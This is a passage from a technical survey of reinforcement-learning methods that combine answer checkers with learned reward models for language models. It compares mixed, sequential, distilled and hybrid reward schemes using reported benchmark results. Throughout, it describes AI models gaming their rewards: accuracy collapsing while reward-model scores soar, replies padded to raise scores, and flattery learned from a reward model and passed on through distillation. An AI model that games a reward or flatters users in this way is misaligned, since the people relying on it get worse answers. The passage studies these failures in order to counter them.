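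| Test | Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's chat benchmark, win rate | 52.7% | 34.3% |
| Text Arena, unadjusted | 1,413 ± 12 | 1,445 ± 7 |
| Text Arena, adjusted for style | 1,420 ± 12 | 1,426 ± 7 |
| Text Arena, adjusted for factual accuracy | 1,441 ± 20 | 1,386 ± 12 |
| IFBench, instructions that a program can check | 70.9% | 82.9% |

The model judge rated the new model far better at chat, but human voters favoured the older model by 32 points before any adjustment, which corresponds to the older model winning about 55% of direct comparisons. The two models are almost level after adjusting for style, and the new one is clearly ahead only in the ranking adjusted for factual accuracy.

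One would expect this pattern if training had partly fitted the preferences of language-model judges. NVIDIA trained the chat specialist against a generative reward model and measured its progress on an internal chat benchmark, so development choices may have favoured replies that such judges score highly. But there are other explanations. Ultra has more than four times as many parameters, so nearly matching it in human votes is a respectable result for the smaller model. The Text Arena figures for the new model are also preliminary, and both models were entered in compressed versions.

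The drop on IFBench may have a simpler cause. Ultra learned from an instruction-following specialist, and NVIDIA describes no such specialist for the new model. The company did not publish scores from straight after the 120 joint updates, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between the model judge and human voters was already there or appeared only with the chat specialist.

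## Controlled comparisons of mixed, single-reward and sequential training

Two models from the same company usually differ in size, data and several training stages, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of mixing rewards. A controlled comparison keeps the model, the algorithm and the number of prompts fixed and changes only the prompts or the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues made such a comparison between a mixed run, single-reward runs, and runs that apply the two rewards one after the other.

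### The design and the scores

Every run in the main comparison started from Qwen3-4B-Base, the pretrained version of an open 4-billion-parameter model. Yin and colleagues trained it for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, in 60 rounds of 1,024 responses each. They used PPO without a KL penalty, so only PPO's clipping and the short run limited how far the policy moved from the base model.

The math prompts were competition problems, and a checker scored the responses against stored answers. The chat prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of open-ended requests. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored whole responses without using a stored answer.

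In the mixed run, which used half of each kind of prompt, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale. Group normalisation would have cancelled this division, but their version of PPO sampled only one response per prompt, so there was no group to normalise.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
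| Checker on math | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Reward model on math | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed: checker on math, reward model on chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Reward model on both halves | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Reward model on chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Checker on math, then reward model on chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Reward model on chat, then checker on math | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

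MATH500 and AIME give the percentage of competition problems solved. The other two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which a language model, Qwen2-72B, rated the policy's reply above one from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figure is adjusted for reply length.

### Changing the reward, then the prompts

The two runs on math prompts alone differ only in the reward, and they score almost the same. Responses to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are correct, and a strong reward model may recognise many correct solutions. The reward mattered more when the training prompts were checkable questions from many subjects, where replacing the checker with the reward model raised AlpacaEval from 35.1 to 47.8.

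With the reward model fixed, switching from math prompts to chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.3 to 61.2 and left the MATH500 score unchanged. Large gains in chat therefore required both a reward model and open-ended prompts.

More surprisingly, the chat-only run improved at math about as much as the checker run, although only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to better reasoning, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% while formatting errors were rare throughout. However, they counted as reasoning errors responses that repeated themselves or merely restated the problem, so part of the gain may come from a base model learning to finish its answers.

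Results with many attempts also suggest that training mostly drew out ability the model already had. Given 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once and the checker-trained model solved 38.9%. The relative gap was much larger on a single attempt, where the base model solved 7.7% and the checker-trained model 14.3%. Training was also very short, at 60 rounds compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A checker may matter much more in a longer training run, once the policy has to learn to solve problems that the base model could not.

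The mixed run and the run with the reward model on both halves used the same prompts. The checker appears to raise MATH500 by 2.4 points and lower AlpacaEval by 7.5. The math gain is doubtful, because a repeat of the run without the checker scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, about the same as the mixed run. The repeat scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, so the chat difference seems more reliable, but the checker may not have caused it. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 only in runs that also had a checker, so the chat half probably had less weight in the mixed run. They did not test other divisors.

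### Did math prompts get in the way of chat?

The mixed run scored 14.7 points below the chat-only run on AlpacaEval, but it also trained on only half as many chat responses, about 30,700. The gap may come from this difference rather than from math training interfering with learning to chat. Yin and colleagues ran a smaller chat-only experiment with 3,000 prompts and 30 rounds, which comes to the same number of chat responses. It scored 46.4, against 46.5 for the mixed run.

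On this evidence, the math prompts neither helped nor hurt the chat half, which just got less training. This is one pair of runs and one benchmark, but it fits the suspicion that mixing only reduces the amount of training on the learned reward. That would slow useful learning as much as it slows an exploit.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues provide a second comparison in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), using GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model with the same reward model. Each run used 10,000 prompts. Training only on math with a checker gave an average of 51.9 on math tests and 22.6 on open-ended ones. A run split evenly between math and open-ended prompts gave 50.4 and 28.2. Training only on open-ended prompts with the reward model gave 28.8 on the open-ended tests, so the mixed run scored only 0.6 points lower on them with half as many open-ended prompts.

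### How far to trust the chat scores

A judge with preferences similar to the reward model's could inflate these chat scores, and may have inflated DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's. To test this, Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, repeat the comparison of replies from three of the runs.

| Judge | AlpacaEval, checker on math | AlpacaEval, reward model on chat | Arena-Hard, checker on math | Arena-Hard, reward model on chat |
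|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 29.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.9 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 40.5 |

The chat-trained model still leads under the second judge, but by a smaller margin. Because the second judge gives lower scores to everything, odds are a fairer comparison than percentage points. The chat-trained model's odds of winning an AlpacaEval comparison were 3.7 times those of the checker-trained model under the first judge and 2.9 times under the second. On Arena-Hard the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.4. Some of the advantage therefore depends on the judge. Both judges are language models and may share preferences that affect the results. Ruling that out would require human raters, which the study didn't use.

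Longer replies could also explain some of the lead, but not all of it. The median AlpacaEval reply was about 440 tokens after checker training on math and 729 after reward-model training on chat. Adjusting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting left most of the lead, at 77.0 to 62.8.

Small differences on AlpacaEval also mean little. During the last five passes through the data, the chat-only run's length-adjusted score rose from 45.1 to 61.2 and its unadjusted win rate from 58.4 to 68.8.

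Yin and colleagues did not measure reward hacking or sycophancy, but one of their results resembles DeepSeek's finding that programming got worse while the reward rose. Over the same five passes, the chat-only run's score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 61.1 to 56.4, a loss of about 19 problems out of 399. Its score on HumanEval, another programming test, did not fall. The MBPP drop may be noise, but a developer who saw a similar drop in a longer run should investigate.

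The comparison is also limited because Yin and colleagues tried the mixed rewards only on the 4-billion-parameter model. They repeated the single-reward runs on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same overall pattern.

Yin and colleagues also trained without extended reasoning, which may matter for chat. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Bhaskar, Ye and Chen trained models against a reward model on chat prompts, with and without reasoning before the reply. The models that reasoned first scored 1.5 to 4 points higher on average. If math prompts teach a policy to reason well, a mixed run with reasoning could help chat more than Yin and colleagues' runs suggest.

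### Training on the rewards in sequence

The run with the checker first and the reward model second beats the mixed run on all four tests in the results table, but it also had twice the training. Each stage lasted the full 60 rounds and had its own 5,000 prompts, and Yin and colleagues did not extend the mixed run to 120 rounds. The sequential run's lead therefore doesn't show that sequential training is better than mixed training.

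The two sequential runs had equal training, so comparing them can show the effect of order. Putting the checker first gave 83.2 on MATH500, compared with 80.4 for the reverse order. When the checker came second, AlpacaEval fell from 61.2 to 52.2 during the math stage, although Arena-Hard held steady. When checkable questions from many subjects replaced the math problems, AlpacaEval fell only to 60.4. The narrow range of the math prompts therefore seems to have contributed more to the drop than the use of a checker.

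*Omni-Thinker* compares sequential and mixed training more fairly, because both schedules use every prompt once. Its tasks were programming, math, general questions and creative writing, and a language-model judge scored only the writing. A preliminary run on each task showed how training on it changed accuracy on the others, and an algorithm used these results to find the order that should cause the least forgetting. The order was programming, math, general questions, then writing. Training in that order beat joint training by 6.2% on average. On general questions, accuracy was 52.2% after ordered training and 48.8% after joint training.

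A poor order can reverse this result. In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on instruction-following, then math, then software engineering. Math accuracy declined during the last stage. Averaged over the three areas, the final model achieved 78% of the improvement that separate specialists did, compared with 88% for a mixed run.

A sequence can therefore do better than a mixture if the developer has measured which tasks damage which others, but it can do worse otherwise. *Omni-Thinker*'s order and Yin and colleagues' better math result both favour leaving the learned reward until the end, as DeepSeek did with R1. This protects chat from being forgotten in later training and lets the developer limit how long the model trains against the reward model. The risk is that no checker penalises damage to math or code during the last stage, unless that stage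 is a mixed run.

### Other ways to score the open-ended half

A mixed run need not use a fixed reward model. In addition to their run with Skywork-Reward-V2, Jiang and colleagues tried replacing the reward model with rules based on a stored reply. A language model picks out the key points of a good reply and a few keywords for each. The content reward then compares the keywords in the policy's response with those in the stored reply:

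$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence for point } m}{\text{length of the longer keyword sequence for point } m}$$

M is the number of key points, and a common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in both replies in the same order. Suppose the stored reply about the bakery has the keywords "rent, reserves, permits" for one point. A response with "rent, permits" scores 2/3 on that point. A response that repeats all three words three times scores only 3/9, so repeating keywords lowers the score. Short programs check style, such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

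With this reward on the open-ended half, the mixed run scored 51.9 on math and 30.7 on open-ended tests. Both scores were higher than those of the mixed run that used the reward model. However, the results depend heavily on the exact rule. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present and ignored order and repetition, the policy wrote very long replies to include more keywords. In training on open-ended prompts alone, this version averaged 17.8 on open-ended tests, compared with 31.1 for the original rule. The method also needs a good stored reply for every prompt, and sound advice about a bakery might share few keywords with the stored reply.

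In *URPO* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues instead used the policy as its own judge. Their batches contain checkable problems, open-ended prompts and sets of replies that people or AI models have already ranked. On the ranked sets, the policy scores the replies and receives a reward from −1 to 1 based on how well its ranking agrees with the known one. On open-ended prompts, it writes a group of replies and scores them itself. These prompts enter only after 100 steps, by which time the policy has had some training in judging.

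On a 7-billion-parameter model, the self-judging policy scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on math. Training with a separate generative reward model gave 42.2 and 32.7. Training with a reward model that outputs a single number gave 36.4 on AlpacaEval, below the model's score of 41.6 before training. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the self-judging policy again beat the one trained with a generative reward model in chat, by 39.3 to 36.8. In math, both rose from 18.8 to nearly 40.

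A policy that scores itself could learn to write replies that exploit its own weaknesses as a judge, and Lu and colleagues used no KL penalty to limit this. They rely on the ranked replies to keep its judgment accurate. Without these, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging, was only 62.4%. Their best-known score, 85.15%, comes from a run with no open-ended prompts, so it does not measure how well a policy judges after training on its own scores. A run with those prompts but without the checkable problems scored 84.7%, which is reassuring, but RewardBench uses other models' replies, and the policy could learn to misjudge its own.

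In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues propose a language-model judge as a common replacement for checkers and reward models. They call the method RLLM. For math, they first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 18,774 responses from the policy itself, which a larger model had marked right or wrong. The judge then supplied the rewards for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers a rule can't reliably compare:

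| Source of the reward | Average on five math competitions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best of three reward models with a single numerical output | 36.1 |
| Rule-based checker with stored answers | 35.7 |
| Trained judge without stored answers | 43.4 |
| Trained judge with stored answers | 43.2 |

The judge's advantage was much smaller on problems that suit a checker, where the judge scored 41.2 without stored answers and the checker scored 39.6. The judge also had to be more capable than the policy. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged a policy of its own size, training it as a judge lowered the result slightly, from 38.8 to 37.8.

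Aggarwal and colleagues trained separate policies for math and chat, with different judges, so their results support using one method for both but do not test it on both in a single run. In the chat experiments, the small policy scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval after training on its own pairwise judgments of its replies, and 43.0 after training on rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2. Here too, another language model judged the benchmark, so the concern about shared preferences remains.

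### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

The main alternative to a mixed run is to keep the rewards separate by training one specialist for each kind of task, then combining the specialists. Merging their weights takes the least compute, but the results vary widely. In *Omni-Thinker*, merging did 12.4% worse than the ordered schedule. Aggarwal and colleagues found that merging two specialists did better than joint training on math problems with different answer formats, scoring 33.2 compared with 29.9.

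Several developers now use on-policy distillation from multiple teachers, which Ma and colleagues describe in three stages. First, supervised training on examples produces a shared starting model. The developer then trains a copy of this model for each domain, using whatever reward suits that domain, and freezes these specialists as teachers. Finally, a student that starts as another copy of the shared model learns from all the teachers.

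In this last stage, the student writes a response to each prompt, and the router sends the response to the teacher for that domain. The teacher doesn't write a response of its own. It only computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. The loss is the average KL divergence of the student from the teacher along the student's response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

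Here π_θ is the student, π_d is the teacher for domain d, and y_{<t} is the part of the response before position t. In the simplest version, each token the student wrote gets its own advantage, log π_d(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t). If the teacher assigns a token probability 0.4 and the student assigns it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39, and if the probabilities are swapped, it is −1.39.

A mixed run has to put a checker's 0 or 1 on the same scale as a reward model's score. Specialist teachers remove this difficulty because every teacher's signal is a difference between log-probabilities. Each specialist can also have its own settings, and a failed run affects only one domain.

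Ma and colleagues compared the main ways of combining training in math, instruction-following and software engineering. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method kept, averaged across the three areas.

| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement |
|---|---|
| Distillation from several teachers | 94% |
| Mixed run | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
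| Supervised training on the specialists' responses | 82% |
| One domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

Distillation had a modest lead over the mixed run, scoring 1.6 to 2.9 points higher on three of the five tests and about a point lower on the other two. For instruction-following and software engineering, distillation needed about 25,000 to 30,000 responses per domain, while the mixed run needed 150,000 to 180,000 to get close to the same level. But the distillation count excludes the separate runs that produced the teachers. None of the tests measured open-ended chat, so the comparison doesn't show how distillation handles skills learned from a reward model.

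### How companies have used it

Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that each teacher learned from rewards specific to its domain. The student matched or beat the relevant teacher on five of the seven tests that Ma and colleagues report. It scored 2.2 points lower than the teacher on IFBench, an instruction-following test, and 0.8 points lower on software repair.

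DeepSeek-V4 was distilled from more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Its training compared the student with the teacher over the whole vocabulary at each position, which gives a more exact KL divergence than using only the token the student chose. In *Train4Merge* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek built these specialist teachers with supervised training followed by GRPO. DeepSeek had therefore moved from R1's mixed final stage to training specialists separately and then distilling them into one student.

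The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe with twelve specialists, in which the KL divergence from the teacher is the entire objective. Xiaomi's later model, MiMo-V2.5, adds an outcome reward to distillation, which lets the student improve on its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) defines the model's advantage as the distillation term plus α times an ordinary advantage from that reward. MiMo-V2.5 also uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for some prompts, where the other teachers might push the student toward unfamiliar behavior. This copy serves the same purpose as the reference model in a KL penalty.

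### Does distillation contain a hacked reward model?

The loss has no term for truth or usefulness. Suppose training with a reward model has led the chat specialist, here the teacher, to open 90% of its replies with praise, while the student does so in 10%. When the student opens with praise, the advantage is ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.2. When it opens in another way, the advantage averages −2.2 or lower. The student therefore learns flattery from the teacher, even though this stage uses no reward model.

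The theory of the KL penalty leads to the same conclusion, because maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the optimal policy. If the chat specialist has reached that optimum, a student that minimises its divergence from the specialist also maximises the same reward-model score under the same penalty, apart from the adjustment for length. Distillation therefore passes on what the specialist learned from the reward model, including the reward model's errors.

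Distillation limits how far the exploitation can go. A policy trained directly against a reward model can keep finding replies with higher scores, whereas a student that already matches its teacher gets no further training signal. Adding an outcome reward, as in MiMo-V2.5, removes this limit if the reward comes from a reward model. Separate training also lets the developer test a finished chat specialist before the student learns from it. If the specialist flatters users, the developer can retrain it without repeating the math and programming runs.

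Experiments on other flaws show that students do not copy their teachers exactly. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained three math specialists from Qwen3-8B and distilled each into a fresh copy of that model. On easier problems, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the teachers scored an average of 11.4 points below the original model, and the students scored 8.6 points below it. The teachers' loss is this large partly because the study counted a test as outside the training range only if at least one teacher had got noticeably worse at it.

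Imitating a flawed teacher does not explain the whole loss. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which generally did better than the original model on the harder problems. Its students still scored 3.0 points below the original model on them. Training on a narrow set of prompts can evidently damage a student even when the teacher has no such weakness. Combining a strong teacher with broader prompts removed the loss.

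Distillation from several teachers lowered scores on the harder problems by an average of 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for a mixed run on the same tasks, so neither method preserved what the original model could do. Students that learned two skills from separate teachers scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on tasks that needed both, such as answering questions about a long body of code.

How far a specialist has moved from the shared starting model may affect what a student learns from it. *Train4Merge* compared pairs of specialists with similar ability, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other on examples. The specialists trained with reinforcement learning had changed their weights less, and their students learned more. On a test of operating a phone, the reinforcement-learning teacher succeeded 23.4% of the time and its best student 24.2%, while the teacher trained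 on examples succeeded 22.8% of the time and its best student 19.9%. A chat specialist that has moved far to exploit its reward model might likewise be harder to copy, but a developer could not rely on this to protect the student, because a model can become sycophantic without moving far.

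## Experiments that score one response with both a checker and a reward model

Some prompts have one right answer but still allow better and worse replies. When the would-be baker asks how long 40,000 euros will last at 2,500 a month, and whether to go ahead, the number must be 16 months, but the advice can be careful or reckless. To train on both correctness and the quality of the advice at once, a developer needs a rule that combines the response's two scores into one reward.

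### Adding, vetoing and ranking

The simplest rule is the weighted sum r = c + wm, where c is the checker's score, m is the reward model's score, and w is the weight on m. A veto rule gives responses that pass the checker the reward model's score and gives all others 0. A third rule uses the reward model to rank responses only against others with the same checker result, so every response that passes ranks above every response that fails.

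The table applies the three rules to four replies with made-up reward-model scores and shows the advantages after group normalisation. The sum uses w = 1. The veto first converts the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. The ranking rule spreads the rewards of rejected replies between −0.1 and 0.1 and those of accepted replies between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Reply | Checker | Reward model | Sum | Veto | Ranking |
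|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "16 months", with questions about rent | 1 | 1.2 | +0.70 | +1.30 | +1.18 |
| "16 months" and nothing else | 1 | 0.2 | −0.30 | +0.65 | +0.78 |
| "20 months", with warm praise | 0 | 2.6 | +1.09 | −0.97 | −0.78 |
| "20 months" and nothing else | 0 | 0.0 | −1.49 | −0.97 | −1.18 |

With the summed reward, the wrong reply with praise gets the largest advantage, and the update makes the bare correct answer less likely. A wrong reply scores higher than a right one whenever w(m_wrong − m_right) is greater than 1. Here, the wrong reply with praise scores higher than the bare correct answer once w exceeds 0.42, and higher than the fuller correct answer once w exceeds 0.71. If the reward model's scores are bounded, keeping w times their range below 1 prevents wrong replies from scoring higher than right ones.

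The veto treats the two wrong replies alike, while the ranking rule penalises the praise less than the bare "20 months". If all four replies are wrong, the veto gives no signal, while the ranking rule leaves the update entirely to the reward model. If all four are right, the reward model alone determines the update under either rule. Narrow bands don't limit the reward model's influence in such groups, because group normalisation cancels their width.

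### Fitting the weights of a sum

OpenAI used addition for safety training in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a policy on refusals into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, so these rules were not checkers in the strict sense. The total reward was

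$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where r is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness and the φ_i are 18 to 23 features, mostly these probabilities.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to the reward model they were going to use. For each of 6,700 prompts they generated four responses of known rank, for example a good refusal, two refusals with flaws and one response with forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimised the average of

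$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

over pairs in which y_a should beat y_b. The loss is zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the reward model gives a judgmental refusal 2.1 and a polite one 1.2, and a single feature separates them, with a value of 1 for the polite refusal and 0 for the other. Its weight must then be at least 1.9. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category turned out to be enough.

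In a human evaluation on 353 prompts, the combined reward gave the best balance between avoiding unsafe content and avoiding needless refusals:

| Reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Reward model also trained on human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness reward model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

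The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two figures. With a smaller policy, using only the rules on safety prompts, without the reward model's score, slightly increased needless refusals, so the learned score was helping. The fit guarantees the right order only for responses like those in the fitting data. If the policy later finds a bad response that scores far above any of them, the weights may be too small.

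Lambert and colleagues had less success adding the two rewards when they developed Tülu 3. On grade-school math problems, they compared a checker alone with a checker plus a reward model's scores, using six KL coefficients from 0.1 to 0.001. The checker alone gave better results on the math test, and adding the scores made the average over all benchmarks noisier. They advise against using the scores. Since a correct answer earned 10 points, the reward model could rank a wrong answer above a right one only by scoring it more than 10 points higher. The harm may therefore have come from noise in the scores of answers with the same checker result. There is also little to judge in a grade-school math response beyond the answer, whereas the reward model used with the OpenAI rules still had to judge how helpful a reply was.

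### HERO: bands set by the checker

*Hybrid Reinforcement*, a paper by researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduces the banded form of ranking used in the table above. Its method, HERO, separates the responses to a prompt by checker result and rescales the reward model's scores within each set:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -a + 2a\,u & \text{if } c = 0\\ 1 - b + 2b\,u & \text{if } c = 1\end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}$$

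The minimum and maximum come from the response's own set, and the bands don't overlap as long as a + b is less than 1. The researchers set a and b to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for others, where they wanted the reward model to have more influence.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If s is the standard deviation of those scores and s̄ its running average, the reward is multiplied by

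$$v(s) = v_{\min} + (v_{\max} - v_{\min})\,\sigma\big(k(s - \bar s)\big)$$

With the settings in the main text (0.5, 2 and k = 5), a prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. But the weight is the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel it. The researchers call the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that their code applies the weight after normalisation, where it would still have an effect. Adding this step raised the score on HardVerify-Math, a set of problems with awkward answer formats, from 69.4% to 73.2%. The gain is about ten problems out of 250 and could be due to chance.

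For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were easy to check, 2,000 that were hard to check, or 1,000 of each. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which specialises in math. For the hard-to-check set, they picked problems where a generated solution failed the checker, so the set probably also includes problems that are merely hard to solve.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
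|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Both | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Both | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO scores highest in every row. Simple weighted sums of the same two scores reached at most 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, about the same as the checker alone at 61.0%. A reward model ten times as large made no clear difference to HERO's results, so how the scores are combined seems to matter more than the size of the reward model.

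Part of the gain probably comes from making up for a poor checker. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones, as one would expect if some rejected answers were right and the reward model scored those higher. When the researchers used no reward model and replaced the checker with a language model that compared each answer with the stored one, the score in the second row rose from 57.1 to 62.5, which is more than half of HERO's advantage over the original checker. The second base model, OctoThinker-8B, gained less. Trained with HERO on easily checked problems, it averaged 32.6 on the hard tests, compared with 30.3 for the checker alone, and it scored lower than the checker-only version on HardVerify-Math.

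HERO beat training with the checker alone by 9.2 points on the hard tests when both were trained on easily checked problems, but by only 2.3 when they were trained on the others. The method helps most where the checker is reliable, which suggests it may help less on prompts that have no checker.

Training on the reward model alone also failed on the hard-to-check problems if it continued. The average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The respectable scores in the table's reward-model column presumably come from checkpoints before the collapse. The same reward model caused no collapse on easily checked problems.

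### G3PO: ranks, and a run three times as long

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, also put the checker first, but discard the sizes of the scores. Their second scorer is a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. They sort the responses by checker result, then by this score, and turn a response's rank ρ into an advantage:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

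The best response has rank 1, and tied responses share their average rank. The four baker replies would get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2.

Even when every right answer ranks above every wrong one, the update can make some wrong answers more likely. In a group of eight with a single right answer, the formula gives +2 to that answer and +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29 to the three wrong answers with the best process scores, so all three become more likely. HERO's narrow bands avoid this because the one right answer pulls the group's mean above the top of the lower band.

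Despite this, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with G3PO averaged 42.1% on seven math benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for the checker alone and 36.4% for the process reward model alone. Three weighted sums scored between 36.0% and 39.5%, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, scored 37.6%.

Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the checker's strict priority, but their best weighted sum casts doubt on that explanation. It weighted the checker at 0.8 and the process score, which runs from 0 to 1, at 0.2. A right answer therefore earned at least 0.8 from the two scores and a wrong one at most 0.2, which puts the responses in the same order as G3PO. The sum still did 2.6 points worse than G3PO. G3PO's even spacing of the ranks may explain the gap, or it may be chance, since each math result comes from one run.

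To see what happens under longer optimisation, they trained on math for three times the usual period and compared G3PO with an unweighted sum:

| Reward | Training period | Accuracy | Average process score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

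Under both methods, the process score and response length rose while accuracy fell. G3PO lost 0.5 points of accuracy, compared with 1.6 for the sum, but its responses became almost twice as long. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that the method limits the loss of accuracy but does not prevent exploitation. On open-ended prompts, a checker has no accuracy to measure, and developers want to avoid longer replies that score higher without adding substance.

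### Falling back on the reward model

A developer can also limit the reward model to groups in which the checker gives every answer the same score. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, skips the prompt when all the answers are right, and uses a process reward model only when all are wrong.

In that case each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so it also gets credit for the steps it leads to. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The trainer then normalises these sums over all steps of all responses to the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling every sum for a prompt by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, which removes one way of exploiting the reward model. The proof doesn't cover adding steps to some responses and not others. The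 method may encourage longer solutions when step scores are positive. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a six-step response gets 3.0, while the first step of a three-step response gets 1.5.

The table gives the average over six math tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 24.8 |
| Process reward model, one score per response | 10.0 |
| The same, but only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
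| Process reward model, scores for each step | 21.7 |
| The same, but only when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the reward model to failed groups made far more difference than scoring individual steps. More than two-thirds of VeriGate's gain over the checker came from a single test, AMC, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on average.

The fallback would also apply to a large share of prompts. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 46% of the prompts in MATH, and after one pass of ordinary GRPO it still failed every attempt on 40%. On a harder collection, the figures were 83% and 78%. The process reward model would supply the training signal for these prompts, where its judgment is least reliable.

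Agrawal and colleagues measured how much exploitation remained on prompts the model could almost never solve, scoring the responses with both the process reward model used in training and a different one. Training on whole-response process scores alone gave 0.51 on the training reward model and 0.03 on the other. VeriGate gave 0.20 and 0.14, a much smaller gap, but it solved no more of the problems.

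*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fallback rule on a model for images and text. The rule scores each response separately. A response that matches the stored answer gets 1, and any other response gets σ(m), the reward model's score squeezed between 0 and 1. A right answer always scores highest, but the margin can be tiny. For the baker's replies, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.93 and 0.5, with advantages of +0.68, +0.68, +0.35 and −1.72. The update would make the wrong reply with warm praise more likely, because its advantage is positive.

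In the experiment, the hybrid nevertheless did as well as or better than either reward alone on most tests:

| Reward | MathVista (math with images) | LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | WildVision (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Exact match | 63.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| Reward model | 60.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
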